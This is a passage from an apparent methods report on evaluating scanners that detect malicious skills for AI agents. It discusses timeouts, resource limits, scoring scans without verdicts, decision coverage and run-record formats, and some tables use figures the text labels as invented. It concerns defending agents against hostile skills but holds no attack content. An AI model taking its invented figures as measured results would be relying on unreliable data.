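With GPT-5.4, scans averaged 20.5 seconds, so at most about a third of them can have taken longer than 60 seconds, and probably far fewer did.

Most of this difference comes from server speed. SkillSpector used 73,200 tokens per skill with Qwen3.6 and 49,300 with GPT-5.4, counting input and output. Qwen3.6 handled 1.5 times as many tokens but took 7.8 times as long, so the team's own machines processed tokens about five times more slowly than the commercial API. An evaluator who used more graphics processors or ran fewer scans in parallel would get different times with the same model.

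A timeout could change a ranking. skill-scanner averaged 69.3 seconds with Qwen3.6 and 21.6 with GPT-5.4, and its F1 was higher with Qwen3.6. As calculated earlier, that lead disappears if about 11% of the Qwen3.6 cases fall back to rules. A 60-second limit could easily cause that many fallbacks, and GPT-5.4 would then rank as the better detector because its server was faster.

The same time limit can end far more of one model's runs than another's. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the time limit ended 12.6% of a 31-billion-parameter model's runs on one set of tasks, but only 0.3% of a smaller model's. The two models ran on different setups, so the difference does not isolate the effect of model size.

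Which model a limit favours depends on whether the limit is set in time, tokens or money. Server speed doesn't affect a token limit, but a limit of 60,000 tokens per skill would stop SkillSpector more often with Qwen3.6 than with GPT-5.4. A spending limit would stop it more often with GPT-5.4, because at the prices Yang and colleagues used, a scan costs about $0.16 with GPT-5.4 and $0.003 with Qwen3.6.

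A strict time limit is still right for some questions. If a hub must return a verdict within 60 seconds on particular hardware, it can't use a scanner that takes 160 seconds. The result's label should then name the hardware, since the result describes a deployment. For a comparison of detection ability, the limit should be loose enough that it rarely stops any scanner.

### How limits move benchmark scores

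The best controlled evidence comes from agents that write code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processor limits. In the strictest setting, the system killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the loosest had no cap. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

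Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agent could now use approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Extra resources therefore made the test more reliable up to three times the recommended level and easier beyond it.

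The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of bug reports from real software projects, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic measured this by running each of 227 problems ten times. One run per setting would probably have missed it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

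Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, varied the time limit directly on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the same benchmark. More than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share depended on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, and was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI.

At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in the simpler Terminus-2. When the team made the limits 32 times longer, the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability between the harnesses was a difference in speed. The team tested the longer limits on only some of the agents because of cost.

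The time limit can also change which model ranks first. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 26 engineering tasks, with limits from 1/128 of the full time to the full time, which is 4 to 18 hours depending on the task. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one-eighth of the full time. The two were level at one-quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full time.

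Cole and colleagues also found that a time limit can affect scores even when no run reaches it. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, and changed nothing else. Its score rose by 14.3 points on an aircraft design task and by 7.1 on a storm-surge forecast, because the model paced its work to the deadline. GLM-5.3 scored the same on the aircraft task whether it had eight hours or sixteen. If a scanner's prompt mentions a time or step limit, the record should include that text as part of the test.

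Comparing the scores of runs that did and didn't time out is much weaker evidence. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the 3.8% of runs that reached a five-hour cap scored 20.7 on average for their partial work, compared with 33.2 for the other runs. Timeouts were twice as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, so task difficulty may explain much of that gap. The low timeout rate is more informative, because even if every capped run had scored 33.2 with more time, the overall average would have risen by less than half a point (0.038 × 12.5).

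None of these experiments tested skill scanners, so the effect sizes may not carry over to them. skill-scanner normally sends one prompt per skill and gains little from extra time once the reply arrives. AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter work in many steps, as coding agents do, so their results are more likely to depend on the time limit.

### Two published policies

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested whether agents could turn reports of 80 known web vulnerabilities into working attacks. They stopped any run that reached 60 minutes and counted it as a failure. They also capped spending at $2 per stage and $5 per task, and averaged three runs of each experiment.

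This policy is simple, and it gives every agent a score on every task. The success rate is a practical measure of how often an agent finishes within an hour and the budget, but it doesn't show whether a failed agent built a faulty attack, worked too slowly or ran out of money. All the agents ran on the same machine, but their models came from three companies, so server speed still affected how much work fitted into the hour.

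Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, compared three scanners that look for malicious code in the files of machine-learning models. Each scanner had its own limit, and the team kept incomplete scans apart from both errors and security judgments. They also published the median running time and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of the scans finished:

| Scanner | Median | 95th percentile | Limit | Limit / 95th percentile |
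|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 14.3 s | 16.26 s | 60 s | 3.7 |
| ModelAudit | 0.96 s | 2.08 s | 10 s | 4.8 |
| Fickling | 0.065 s | 0.081 s | 5 s | 62 |

The limits look unfair to Fickling, which got a twelfth of ModelScan's time, but Fickling had the most room relative to its needs.

ModelScan gave no definitive result for 78 of the 145 groups of files. A 60-second timeout can explain at most about nine of these, because only about nine of ModelScan's 170 scans can have taken longer than 16.26 seconds. A count of failures alone, without running times, would not have allowed this check. The team did not keep details of the processor, memory or storage, so they warn against comparing the times with those from other machines.

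The second policy is better for comparing scanners because it separates slowness from wrong judgments. An evaluator can decide later how to score the incomplete cases, but only if the results still identify them.

### Choosing a limit and testing it

An evaluator can base the time limit on a pilot, a small trial run without tight limits. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own running time, shows one way to measure that time. It removes each benchmark's time caps and runs a timer outside the agent's sandbox, from task delivery to the end of the session. A scanner pilot should use a random sample of the skills, and the same hardware and number of parallel scans as the main run. For hosted models, it should cover several times of day. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because API response times vary with traffic, but it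 has not measured the effect.

The following latencies are invented. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models in one scanner and pilots both on 100 skills:

| Invented pilot result | Model A, own server | Model B, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 95 s | 14 s |
| 95th percentile | 290 s | 42 s |
| Longest scan | 640 s | 110 s |
| Scans over 60 s | 71 | 2 |

A 60-second limit would stop 71% of the scans with model A and 2% with model B. Instead, the evaluator takes the slower model's 95th-percentile scan time, triples it to get 870 seconds, rounds up to 900 and uses that limit for both models. The longer limit is unnecessary for B but harmless.

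The 99th percentile would be a less reliable basis than the 95th. A random sample of 100 skills has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing all of the slowest 1%, but only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing all of the slowest 5%. The factor of three is a judgment that allows for slow cases the pilot missed. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks, they used a smaller margin of at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution needs.

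The call timeout has to fit inside the case timeout. If the longest single call in the pilot took 110 seconds, the evaluator might allow two attempts of up to 200 seconds each, with a 1-second wait between them. A call that times out on both attempts then uses 401 seconds of a 900-second case timeout, which leaves 499 for the rest of the scan.

The evaluator should fix all the limits before seeing any scores. The order of models in OWE-Bench changes with the limit, so an evaluator who has already seen the scores could easily choose, even unintentionally, the limit at which a favoured scanner does best.

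During the main run, the script should save both the limits and the time, attempts and tokens each case actually used. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn across tasks, declares ceilings of 12 model calls, 16 tool calls and 600 seconds for one group of tasks. It notes that these declared ceilings differ from recorded usage, and that its runs are not a certified comparison at equal budgets.

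The script also needs a rule for what counts against the time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data science problems, counts the time from the start of the run to the end of the agent's work, excluding scoring. It allows a small grace period because the timer is not exact, and it marks any run that exceeds the grace period as a timeout, even if the agent has left a result file. For a scanner, the rule should also specify whether queue time counts.

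Suppose the main run covers 1,000 skills, 600 of them malicious, and six scans with Model A time out. The evaluator reruns those six with every limit tripled. Five finish and one is still running after 2,700 seconds, which suggests it is stuck. Even if all six skills were malicious and the scanner flagged each one when given more time, recall would rise by only one percentage point, so the original results can stand. If 60 scans time out instead, the evaluator should raise the limit and repeat the whole run, because giving extra time only to the slow scans would treat them differently from the rest.

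Finished scans also need checking, because a scanner that makes several calls may return a verdict even when one of them times out. The evaluator reruns 100 randomly chosen finished skills with the tripled limits. Some verdicts will change regardless of the limits. In the three SkillSpector runs with Qwen3.6 by Yang and colleagues, 57.4% of the MalWild skills and 11.7% of those from SkillBench-1650, another of their datasets, did not get the same verdict every time. When three block-or-pass verdicts are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two of those runs differed, on average, on about 38% of the MalWild skills and 8% of the SkillBench-1650 skills.

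To separate the effect of the longer limits from random variation between runs, the evaluator also reruns the same 100 skills with the original limits. If eight verdicts change with the original limits and nine with the longer ones, there is no sign that the limits affected the verdicts. With a sample this size, about 16 verdicts would have to change with the longer limits, against eight with the original ones, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a smaller effect would require a larger sample or several reruns.

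## Scoring cases that have no valid verdict

Even with well-chosen limits, some cases in a large run end without a valid verdict. A verdict is valid if the declared mode and model produced it within the declared limits. The scan may have timed out or crashed, the model may have refused, or the scanner may have fallen back to its rules. The evaluator can exclude such a case, count it as wrong, keep any verdict the scanner substituted, or run it again.

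| Treatment | Question the score answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the case | How accurate are the verdicts that the scanner does give? | A scanner that gives up on hard cases looks better than one that attempts them |
| Count it as wrong | How often does the scanner deliver a correct verdict under these conditions? | An overloaded server looks like poor detection |
| Keep the substitute verdict | How well does the whole service work, including its fallback? | The named model gets credit or blame for verdicts it did not produce |
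| Run it again | What would the scanner have decided without the fault? | Extra attempts favour the scanner that gets more of them |

Whether a case with no valid verdict counts as wrong depends on what the hub does with the skill. If the hub publishes skills that its scanner could not judge, the malicious ones are misses and the benign ones do no harm. If it holds them back, it stops the malicious ones but raises false alarms on the benign ones. Counting both kinds as wrong gives the lowest possible score, but no hub publishes only the malicious ones and holds back only the benign ones. A score meant to describe a deployment should follow the hub's actual policy.

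### Decision coverage

The comparison of three model-file scanners by Lan and colleagues shows how much the treatment of such cases can matter. Their 170 synthetic files form 145 families, each grouping a file with its renamed copies so that the copies do not count as separate successes or failures. Seventy families are malicious, 65 are benign, and ten contain deliberately damaged files, which the team left unlabeled.

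The team gives each result one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Counts towards accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The scan finished with a relevant security finding | yes |
| Clean | The scan finished without one | yes |
| Not applicable | The scanner does not claim to cover the file format | no |
| Scan incomplete | The scanner reached no definitive judgment | no |
| Scanner error | The scan failed, or the team's program could not read its output | no |
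| Non-security finding | The scanner reported something unrelated, such as a licensing problem | no |

Some scanners exit with an error code when they find something, so the team's program keeps a valid detection whatever the exit code.

Leaving out non-security findings could inflate a scanner's score, because a scanner that finishes analyzing a malicious file and reports only a licensing problem has missed the attack. The choice made no difference here because this outcome occurred only on the ten damaged families.

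Lan and colleagues call a judgment definitive if it counts as a true or false positive or a true or false negative. For each scanner they add these up and divide by the size of the collection in two ways:

D = TP + FP + TN + FN

corpus-wide rate = D / 145

labelled-family rate = D / 135

ModelScan returned definitive verdicts on 67 cases, which is 46.2% of the whole corpus and 49.6% of the labelled cases. The labelled-family rate is the better measure of decision coverage, the share of labelled cases for which a scanner returned a definitive verdict. The corpus-wide rate also counts files without labels, whose verdicts nobody can score, so ModelAudit reaches only 93.1% on it even though it finished every analysis.

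These are the results on the labelled families, with F1 calculated from the counts:

| Scanner | True positives | False positives | True negatives | False negatives | Decision coverage | F1 on decided families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 49.6% | 1.00 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 81.5% | 0.71 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.70 |

ModelScan has a perfect F1, but it returned a verdict for fewer than half of the labelled families. High coverage doesn't guarantee quality either. ModelAudit returned a verdict for every family but wrongly flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. A program that blocked everything would also have full coverage, and its F1 would be 0.68.

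Fickling's small lead over ModelAudit comes from the 25 families that Fickling does not cover, ten of them malicious. If a hub published files from those families unchecked, Fickling's F1 would be 0.67 and ModelAudit would be ahead.

Comparing the scanners only on families that all three decided would not solve the problem, because their recall would be identical. Fickling detected 60 malicious families, including all 48 that ModelScan left undecided, so all three scanners decided only 12 of the 70 malicious families. Each scanner detected all 12.

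### Best and worst cases

An evaluator can calculate how far the missing verdicts could move a score. Let M be the number of malicious cases, U the number of malicious cases without a verdict, and V the number of benign cases without one. In the worst case the scanner would have misjudged every undecided case, and in the best case it would have judged them all correctly:

lowest recall = TP / M

highest recall = (TP + U) / M

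lowest F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + V + FN + U)

highest F1 = 2(TP + U) / (2(TP + U) + FP + FN)

The two recall figures differ by U / M, the share of malicious cases without a verdict. The smaller this share is, the more precisely a reader can know the recall.

ModelScan decided 45 of 65 benign families (69%) but only 22 of 70 malicious ones (31%). Its recall is 22/22 on the malicious families it decided and 22/70 if the undecided ones count as misses. These are the scores under each treatment:

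| Treatment of ModelScan's 68 undecided labelled families | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Published unchecked | 31% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Held back | 100% | 31% | 0.88 |
| All counted as wrong | 31% | 31% | 0.39 |
| All counted as right | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The published results are consistent with an F1 anywhere from 0.39 to 1.00 for ModelScan, so it could be the best or the worst of the three scanners on this collection. As calculated earlier, the 60-second time limit explains only a few of the incomplete scans, and the team gives no cause for the rest.

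The study also tests what happens when another scanner supplies the missing verdicts. ModelAudit detects all 48 malicious families that ModelScan left undecided, but it also flags all 20 undecided benign families. Substituting ModelAudit's verdicts therefore gives the same counts as holding back every undecided file, which requires no second scanner. Lan and colleagues warn against reading the 48 detections as proof that a combination of scanners decides such cases correctly.

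### Missing verdicts are not random

Excluding a few cases would do little harm if failures were equally common among malicious and benign skills, but in Yang and colleagues' results, all 53 skillscan-security errors occurred on malicious skills.

Yang and colleagues left errors out of their rates, so the published recall covers only 833 of the 886 malicious skills (709 true positives and 124 false negatives).

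| Treatment of the 53 errors | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, as published | 0.851 | 0.771 |
| Counted as misses | 0.800 | 0.749 |
| Counted as detections | 0.860 | 0.783 |

Malicious skills make up 60% of the collection. If errors were unrelated to the label, the chance that 53 errors would all occur on malicious skills would be less than one in 100 billion. Attacks built from the same template may fail together, so the real probability is higher, but coincidence is still not a plausible explanation.

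The errors are also concentrated in one dataset. Yang and colleagues publish the scanner's recall for each dataset, and those figures and the total of 709 detections imply that 51 of the 53 errors occurred on SkillTrustBench. The scanner judged 99 malicious skills there and detected 95 of them, which gives the published recall of 0.960. Counting the 51 errors as misses lowers recall to 95 of 150, or 0.633.

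The way errors are scored changes the ranking of the rules-only scanners on SkillTrustBench. When errors are excluded, skillscan-security has much higher recall than SkillSpector (0.807) and skill-scanner (0.747). When errors count as misses, its recall falls below both, and its F1 drops from 0.640 to 0.546. Decision coverage is 96.4% for the whole collection but only 66% for the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench, so a reader could not have seen the problem from the overall figure.

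A hub that publishes skills without a verdict also gives attackers a reason to write skills that a scanner cannot finish scanning. An evaluator who drops such skills from the score leaves that weakness out of the results.

In other datasets too, information can be missing more often for some outcomes than for others. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied 65,175 skill listings on ClawHub and checked three weeks later which were still there. File information was missing for 5.12% of the listings that had disappeared but only 0.38% of those that remained. Dropping incomplete records would have removed a larger share of the listings that disappeared than of those that remained.

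### High coverage of part of a skill

Other evaluators had almost no missing verdicts. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran three scanners without a language model on 9,740 skills from public datasets. Of the 29,220 scans, three produced no verdict. One failed on an input of about 21 megabytes. The other two were scans of the same file, which had invalid text encoding. Cisco's scanner failed on it, and SkillFortify reported that it had found no skill.

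Wang and colleagues give every technical failure a separate status and never count it as a benign verdict. Without this rule, a careless script could have recorded "no skill found" as "clean". They calculate accuracy from the successful scans and report coverage beside it. Each scanner had at most two failures, so any other treatment would have given practically the same scores.

All three scanners had coverage of at least 99.98%, yet they detected only 3.3%, 6.4% and 56.6% of the malicious skills. Xiong and Zhang found a similar contrast on ClawHub. They define coverage as the share of listings for which a scanner's status is readable, so they can measure it without knowing which skills are malicious. Coverage was between 97.19% and 99.42% for the three scanners that the hub displays. Two reviewers then judged a sample of 180 listings. After weighting the sample to represent the 276 listings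 eligible for the check, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the scanners had flagged between 21.67% and 61.06% of the listings that deserved a flag.

The two sets of figures do not cover the same listings. All three scanners gave a clear status for 61,990 listings (95.11%), and the reviewers' sample came entirely from this group. The scanners' accuracy on the other 3,185 is therefore unknown.

A scanner can also return a verdict after reading only part of a skill. Wang and colleagues gave each scanner only the SKILL.md file, without any accompanying scripts, so full coverage in their study means a verdict on every SKILL.md file, not on every complete skill. SkillSpector's rules blocked 3.3% of the malicious skills in this test. They blocked 52.0% when Yang and colleagues ran them on folders that included companion files where the datasets supplied them. The two collections also contain different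 skills, so the missing files may explain only some of the gap.

Size and format limits have the same effect inside a scanner. SkillSpector and skillscan-security missed one malicious skill, omnicogg, because its README file exceeded their size limits. ClawHub-Mod missed it because it treated the file containing the attack as invalid text and skipped it. Yang and colleagues count these results as misses, which is right for a hub that would have published the skill, but the error column doesn't show that the scanners never read the attack.

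The same is true of the 39 misses described earlier in which skill-scanner left the instruction text out of its prompt. The scanner's error count is zero with all three models. If an assisted verdict is valid only when the model received the whole skill, none of these 39 cases has a valid verdict.

The evaluator needs to find every trimmed skill, malicious or benign, blocked or passed, and treat them all alike. Removing only those 39 misses would raise skill-scanner's recall over the three models from 92.5% (2,458 of 2,658 malicious cases) to 93.9%. But the scanner must also have trimmed some skills that it blocked anyway, perhaps because a rule matched, and those would still count as successes.

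Treating an incomplete inspection as a sign of malice causes false alarms. Yang and colleagues examined 707 findings behind skill-vetter's false alarms and traced 107 of them to code that was missing or that the scanner could not inspect. They recommend treating such gaps as uncertainty.

### A scoring rule to fix before the run

The evaluator should choose a rule for scoring cases without a valid verdict before seeing any results, because different rules can favour different scanners. The rule should cover the primary score, decision coverage, the bounds and reruns.

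A comparison of detection ability can use F1 over valid verdicts as its primary score and report recall and the false-positive rate beside it. A case has no valid verdict if the scan failed, the model refused, a fallback produced the verdict, or the model received only part of the skill. Any verdicts the service returned for these cases are still useful for a separate score of the whole service. A comparison meant to choose a scanner for a particular hub should instead include every labelled case in its primary score and treat undecided skills according to the hub's policy.

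Decision coverage belongs in the same table as the score, with separate figures for malicious and benign cases. An evaluation that uses several datasets should report coverage for each dataset, because the gap in SkillTrustBench was not visible in the pooled figure for skillscan-security.

When verdicts are missing, one scanner is clearly ahead of another on the cases tested only if its lowest possible F1 is above the other's highest. For example, SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 had three errors, one on a malicious skill and two on benign ones, so its F1 lies between 0.791 and 0.793. The range for skillscan-security is 0.749 to 0.783, so SkillSpector ranks higher whatever the missing verdicts would have been. However, its lead could be as small as 0.008, and its F1 can vary by more than that between runs. The bounds account only for missing verdicts, so the evaluator has to measure that variation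 separately.

Reruns need a limit because they raise coverage quickly. If a scan fails 20% of the time for reasons unrelated to the skill, one attempt gives 80% coverage and three attempts give 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). A scanner allowed three attempts would look far more reliable than one that fails just as often per attempt but is allowed only one.

Rerunning cases because of their verdicts is worse. Suppose a scanner blocks a malicious skill in half of its runs. If the evaluator repeats the scan only after a miss, up to twice, the chance of recording a detection rises from 50% to 87.5%. In practice, when Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times with Qwen3.6, 64.3% of the MalWild skills did not get the same verdict each time.

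Lan and colleagues ran each scanner once on each file, and Wang and colleagues also scanned each skill once. A single attempt is reasonable for offline scanners, since a file with invalid encoding will fail again. For scanners that call a hosted model, allowing up to two reruns is a sensible compromise, under conditions that apply to every system alike:

- A script selects the cases from recorded technical failures, without access to the labels.
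- The rerun uses the same model, settings and time limits as the first attempt.
- The first valid verdict is final, and the evaluator saves the failed attempts.
- A refusal does not qualify for a rerun, because it is part of how the model responds to the skill. As with Fable 5, the way an evaluator counts refusals can change a score dramatically.

Tests with longer time limits, such as those in the previous section, are a separate check and do not replace verdicts in the main score.

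The rule should also state when too many verdicts are missing to report a score. If more than 5% of the malicious or benign cases in a dataset still have no valid verdict after the reruns, the evaluator can look for the cause, fix it if possible and repeat that dataset for every system. With that threshold, missing verdicts leave recall uncertain by at most five percentage points. The 5% figure is a judgment, and comparing two scanners with similar scores may need a stricter one. If the cause lies in the scanner, such as a file format it cannot read, repeating the run will not help, and the low coverage is one of the evaluation's results.

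## Writing the run record and reporting the results

An evaluator can apply a scoring rule only if the saved results show what happened in each case. A list of skills and verdicts doesn't show that, so the evaluator also needs a run record, a machine-readable file containing the run's configuration and the model calls, failures and components behind every verdict.

### An example record

This record belongs to an invented assisted run over 200 skills. It shows two of the 200 cases, with shortened hashes.

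```json
{
  "run": {
    "id": "assisted-01",
    "scanner": {"name": "example-scanner", "version": "3.2.0",
                "rules_sha256": "9f2c...", "blocks_at": "HIGH"},
    "requested": {"mode": "assisted", "provider": "example-provider",
                  "model": "example-model-2026-09-01",
                  "fallback_models": [],
                  "settings": {"effort": "high", "temperature": 0,
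                               "max_output_tokens": 8000}},
    "limits": {"call_seconds": 200, "attempts_per_call": 2,
               "case_seconds": 900, "run_seconds": 172800,
               "case_reruns": 0},
    "dataset": {"name": "example-skills", "cases": 200,
                "sha256": "41b7..."},
    "script": {"sha256": "c80e...", "python_hash_seed": 0},
    "started": "2026-10-01T08:00:00Z",
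    "finished": "2026-10-01T10:12:40Z"
  },
  "cases": [
    {
      "id": "s-017",
      "input_complete": true,
      "calls": [
        {"served_model": "example-model-2026-09-01",
         "stop_reason": "end", "attempts": 1, "seconds": 21.4,
         "input_tokens": 6120, "output_tokens": 410, "error": null}
      ],
      "components": {"rules": "completed", "model": "completed"},
      "verdict": "block",
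      "decided_by": ["model"],
      "seconds": 22.0
    },
    {
      "id": "s-018",
      "input_complete": true,
      "calls": [
        {"served_model": null,
         "stop_reason": null, "attempts": 2, "seconds": 401.0,
         "input_tokens": null, "output_tokens": null,
         "error": "timeout"}
      ],
      "components": {"rules": "completed", "model": "failed"},
      "verdict": "pass",
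      "decided_by": ["rules"],
      "seconds": 401.6
    }
  ]
}
```

In case s-017, the model answered on the first attempt and its finding led to the block. In s-018, both attempts timed out and the scanner passed the skill on its rules alone.

The run record combines information from three sources. The script that starts the scans provides the limits and the total time. The provider's responses give the served model, stop reason and token counts, which a proxy can log independently of the scanner. The scanner's own report gives the status of each component. The model's status should be "completed" only if every call succeeded and the scanner could read every reply. Other useful values are "partial", "refused" and "skipped".

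The run record uses null, not zero, for unknown values. In s-018, for example, the provider may have generated text before the timeout, so a token count of zero could be wrong.

For a blocked skill, the `decided_by` field names the components whose findings were serious enough to block it. When a skill passes, the verdict depends on every component that finished without such a finding, so the field should list them all.

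The record deliberately omits the labels "malicious" and "benign". Keeping them in a separate file prevents the script that selects failed cases for a rerun from reading them. It is also safer to write each case to disk as soon as it finishes, so that a crash doesn't destroy the record of earlier cases.

### Computing the mode from the cases

The `requested` block describes what the evaluator asked for. To find out what happened, a script has to work through the case entries:

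Each case's observed mode depends on which components worked during the run. The rules component counts as having worked if its recorded status is `completed`. The model component must also have at least one call with no recorded error. The mode is `assisted` if both components worked, `rules-only` if only the rules did, `live` if only the model did, and `none` if neither did.

def is_valid(case, run):
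    wanted = run["requested"]
    return (case["verdict"] in ("block", "pass")
            and case["input_complete"]
            and case["seconds"] <= run["limits"]["case_seconds"]
            and observed_mode(case) == wanted["mode"]
            and all(c["served_model"] == wanted["model"]
                    for c in case["calls"]))
```

For s-018, `observed_mode` returns "rules-only" and `is_valid` returns false. If the script had copied the mode from the configuration, it would have labelled all 200 cases "assisted", no matter how many calls had failed.

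The function requires both a status from the scanner and a successful call in the log. A scanner that wrongly reports its model step as completed will fail this test if no call succeeded. The function compares model names strictly, so an evaluator who requested an alias needs a list of the dated names the provider may return for it.

The time limit used in a run can also differ from the configured one. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) ran 328 attack cases on 20 combinations of agent program and model. Each case file sets a time limit between 900 and 3,600 seconds, but a batch-wide option can override it. Copying limits from the case files would therefore give the wrong values for any batch with an override. The team saves these overrides with the run.

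The same benchmark has a fallback in its own analysis, and the team records its use. A language model reads the safe runs and decides whether the agent deliberately defended itself. If the model's reply is malformed, the program asks once more. After a second failure, an ordinary parser recovers the answer or applies a preset one. The archive stores the parsing status with each decision, so the team can count how many came from the parser.

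### What existing records contain

No common format covers all of this. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work and finds that the papers' assessment protocols often can't be compared with one another.

In one recent benchmark, Hong and colleagues log an "audit record" for each combination of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge. In another, Zhou and colleagues keep a summary file for each run, along with message histories, logs and output files.

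| Information | Hong and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | identifier and generation settings | name of the route to the model |
| Served model for each call | not listed | not listed |
| Calls | query count, with helper-model calls also logged | sequence of messages and tool calls |
| Time | running time and timestamps | execution time, and time limits with overrides |
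| Failures | not listed | execution status, errors and missing evidence |
| Software | configuration of each component | program version, container and adapter |
| Test data | dataset and sample identifiers | case and source-task identifiers |
| Components behind a verdict | judge's decision and configuration | triggered signals and checker outputs |

Neither record has a field for execution mode, which is unsurprising because neither was meant for scanners that combine rules with a model. The lack of a field for the served model matters for a wider range of evaluations. Zhou and colleagues sent requests through a relay under route names, and the route called "gemini3.1-pro" led to a model named gemini-3.1-pro-preview. They disclose this, but a reader with only the route name would not know that the model was a preview version.

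In the metrics that Hong and colleagues publish, the number of logged attack queries may include calls to helper models and judges, so a count above zero doesn't prove that the model under test answered. The example record avoids this problem by listing the served model for each call.

Zhou and colleagues are more thorough about software. Three of their four agent programs ran from container images tagged "latest", a tag that can later point to a different image, so they also give each image's digest, a hash of its contents. They ask anyone who reproduces the benchmark to state the versions of the case package, container, agent program, adapter, analysis code and result archive. The adapter, which is easy to forget, translates between the agent program and the model's interface, so changing it can alter what the model receives.

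Two general software standards cover other parts of the record. The SARIF report format has an invocation object for details such as the exit code, start and end times, and whether the tool ran successfully. It has no dedicated field for a language model's name, so an evaluator would have to put it in a custom property. OpenTelemetry, a standard for tracing what software does, has separate fields for the requested model and the model named in the response. Those fields describe a model call, which the evaluator still has to connect to a case and a verdict.

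Published guidance is less specific about failures. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that may still change, proposes 55 metrics. Every metric is a pass rate, and a case without a timely response counts as a failure. If the server stopped responding altogether, the agent would score 0%, the worst possible result. In Agent Security Bench, rejected requests instead led to an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible result. A separate count of failed runs would reveal the problem under either rule.

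### Declared modes in a published benchmark

*ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (Ibrahim and Salama, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which encryption algorithm produced a file. One table lists the execution mode of each of the benchmark's eight tiers. Models answer live in the first three tiers and work as agents with tools in the fourth, while the fifth uses a "deterministic heuristic". The remaining tiers use conventional machine learning and automated changes to the files.

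Tier 5 is meant to test whether models do better when they have to reason step by step, write code or correct themselves. To avoid the cost of thousands of calls, the team replaced the models with a fixed rule based on their answers in a pilot. The rule uses only the file's size. For example, if the size is a multiple of 16 bytes, the rule predicts the AES family.

The declaration matters because the rule scored much higher than the models. It scored 47.2% on 7,000 files, while three live models that saw only the encrypted data averaged 30.8% on 127 files. The two collections differ, so the gap is approximate, but a reader who mistook Tier 5 for a live result would overestimate the models. A fixed rule also can't show whether reasoning helps a model. Ibrahim and Salama acknowledge in their limitations that their claim for the larger collections is an extrapolation.

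The paper's labels are inconsistent. For the 127-file version of Tier 5, the results table lists the method as a heuristic, while the conclusion refers to "direct live observation". All three reasoning formats scored exactly 46.4%, which fits a fixed rule better than live observation.

One of Ibrahim and Salama's conclusions depends on whether Tier 2 is correctly labeled as live. In this tier, the system sees only the filename, which contains the algorithm's name. The table of tiers lists it as live, but the results section attributes its 100% accuracy to a text-matching program. In Tier 1, live models saw both the filename and the encrypted data and scored 71.7%. Ibrahim and Salama conclude that the encrypted data distracts the models from the filename. They may be right, but if no model took part in Tier 2, the gap is only between models and a text-matching program. To test the claim, they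 would have to give the same models the filename alone.

The reported total of 761 live inferences suggests that Tier 2 was not live, because it equals the 381 from Tier 1 plus the 380 from Tier 3. Three models and 127 files should give 381 results in each tier, so one is missing from Tier 3. It probably belongs to Nemotron Super, whose published accuracy of 37.3% matches 47 correct answers out of 126 but not out of 127. One missing result hardly affects the score, but an entry for each case would show which file it was and what went wrong.

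### A results table with separate modes

The results table should have one row for each requested mode, so that readers don't mistake a rules-only score for an assisted one. In the invented example used so far, the evaluator scanned 100 malicious and 100 benign skills once in each mode, and turned the rules off for the live run.

| Requested mode (invented data) | Valid verdicts, malicious / benign | Fallbacks | No verdict | Decision coverage | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Possible F1 |
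|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-only | 100 / 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Assisted | 95 / 97 | 6 | 2 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Live | 96 / 98 | 0 | 6 | 97% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84–0.87 |

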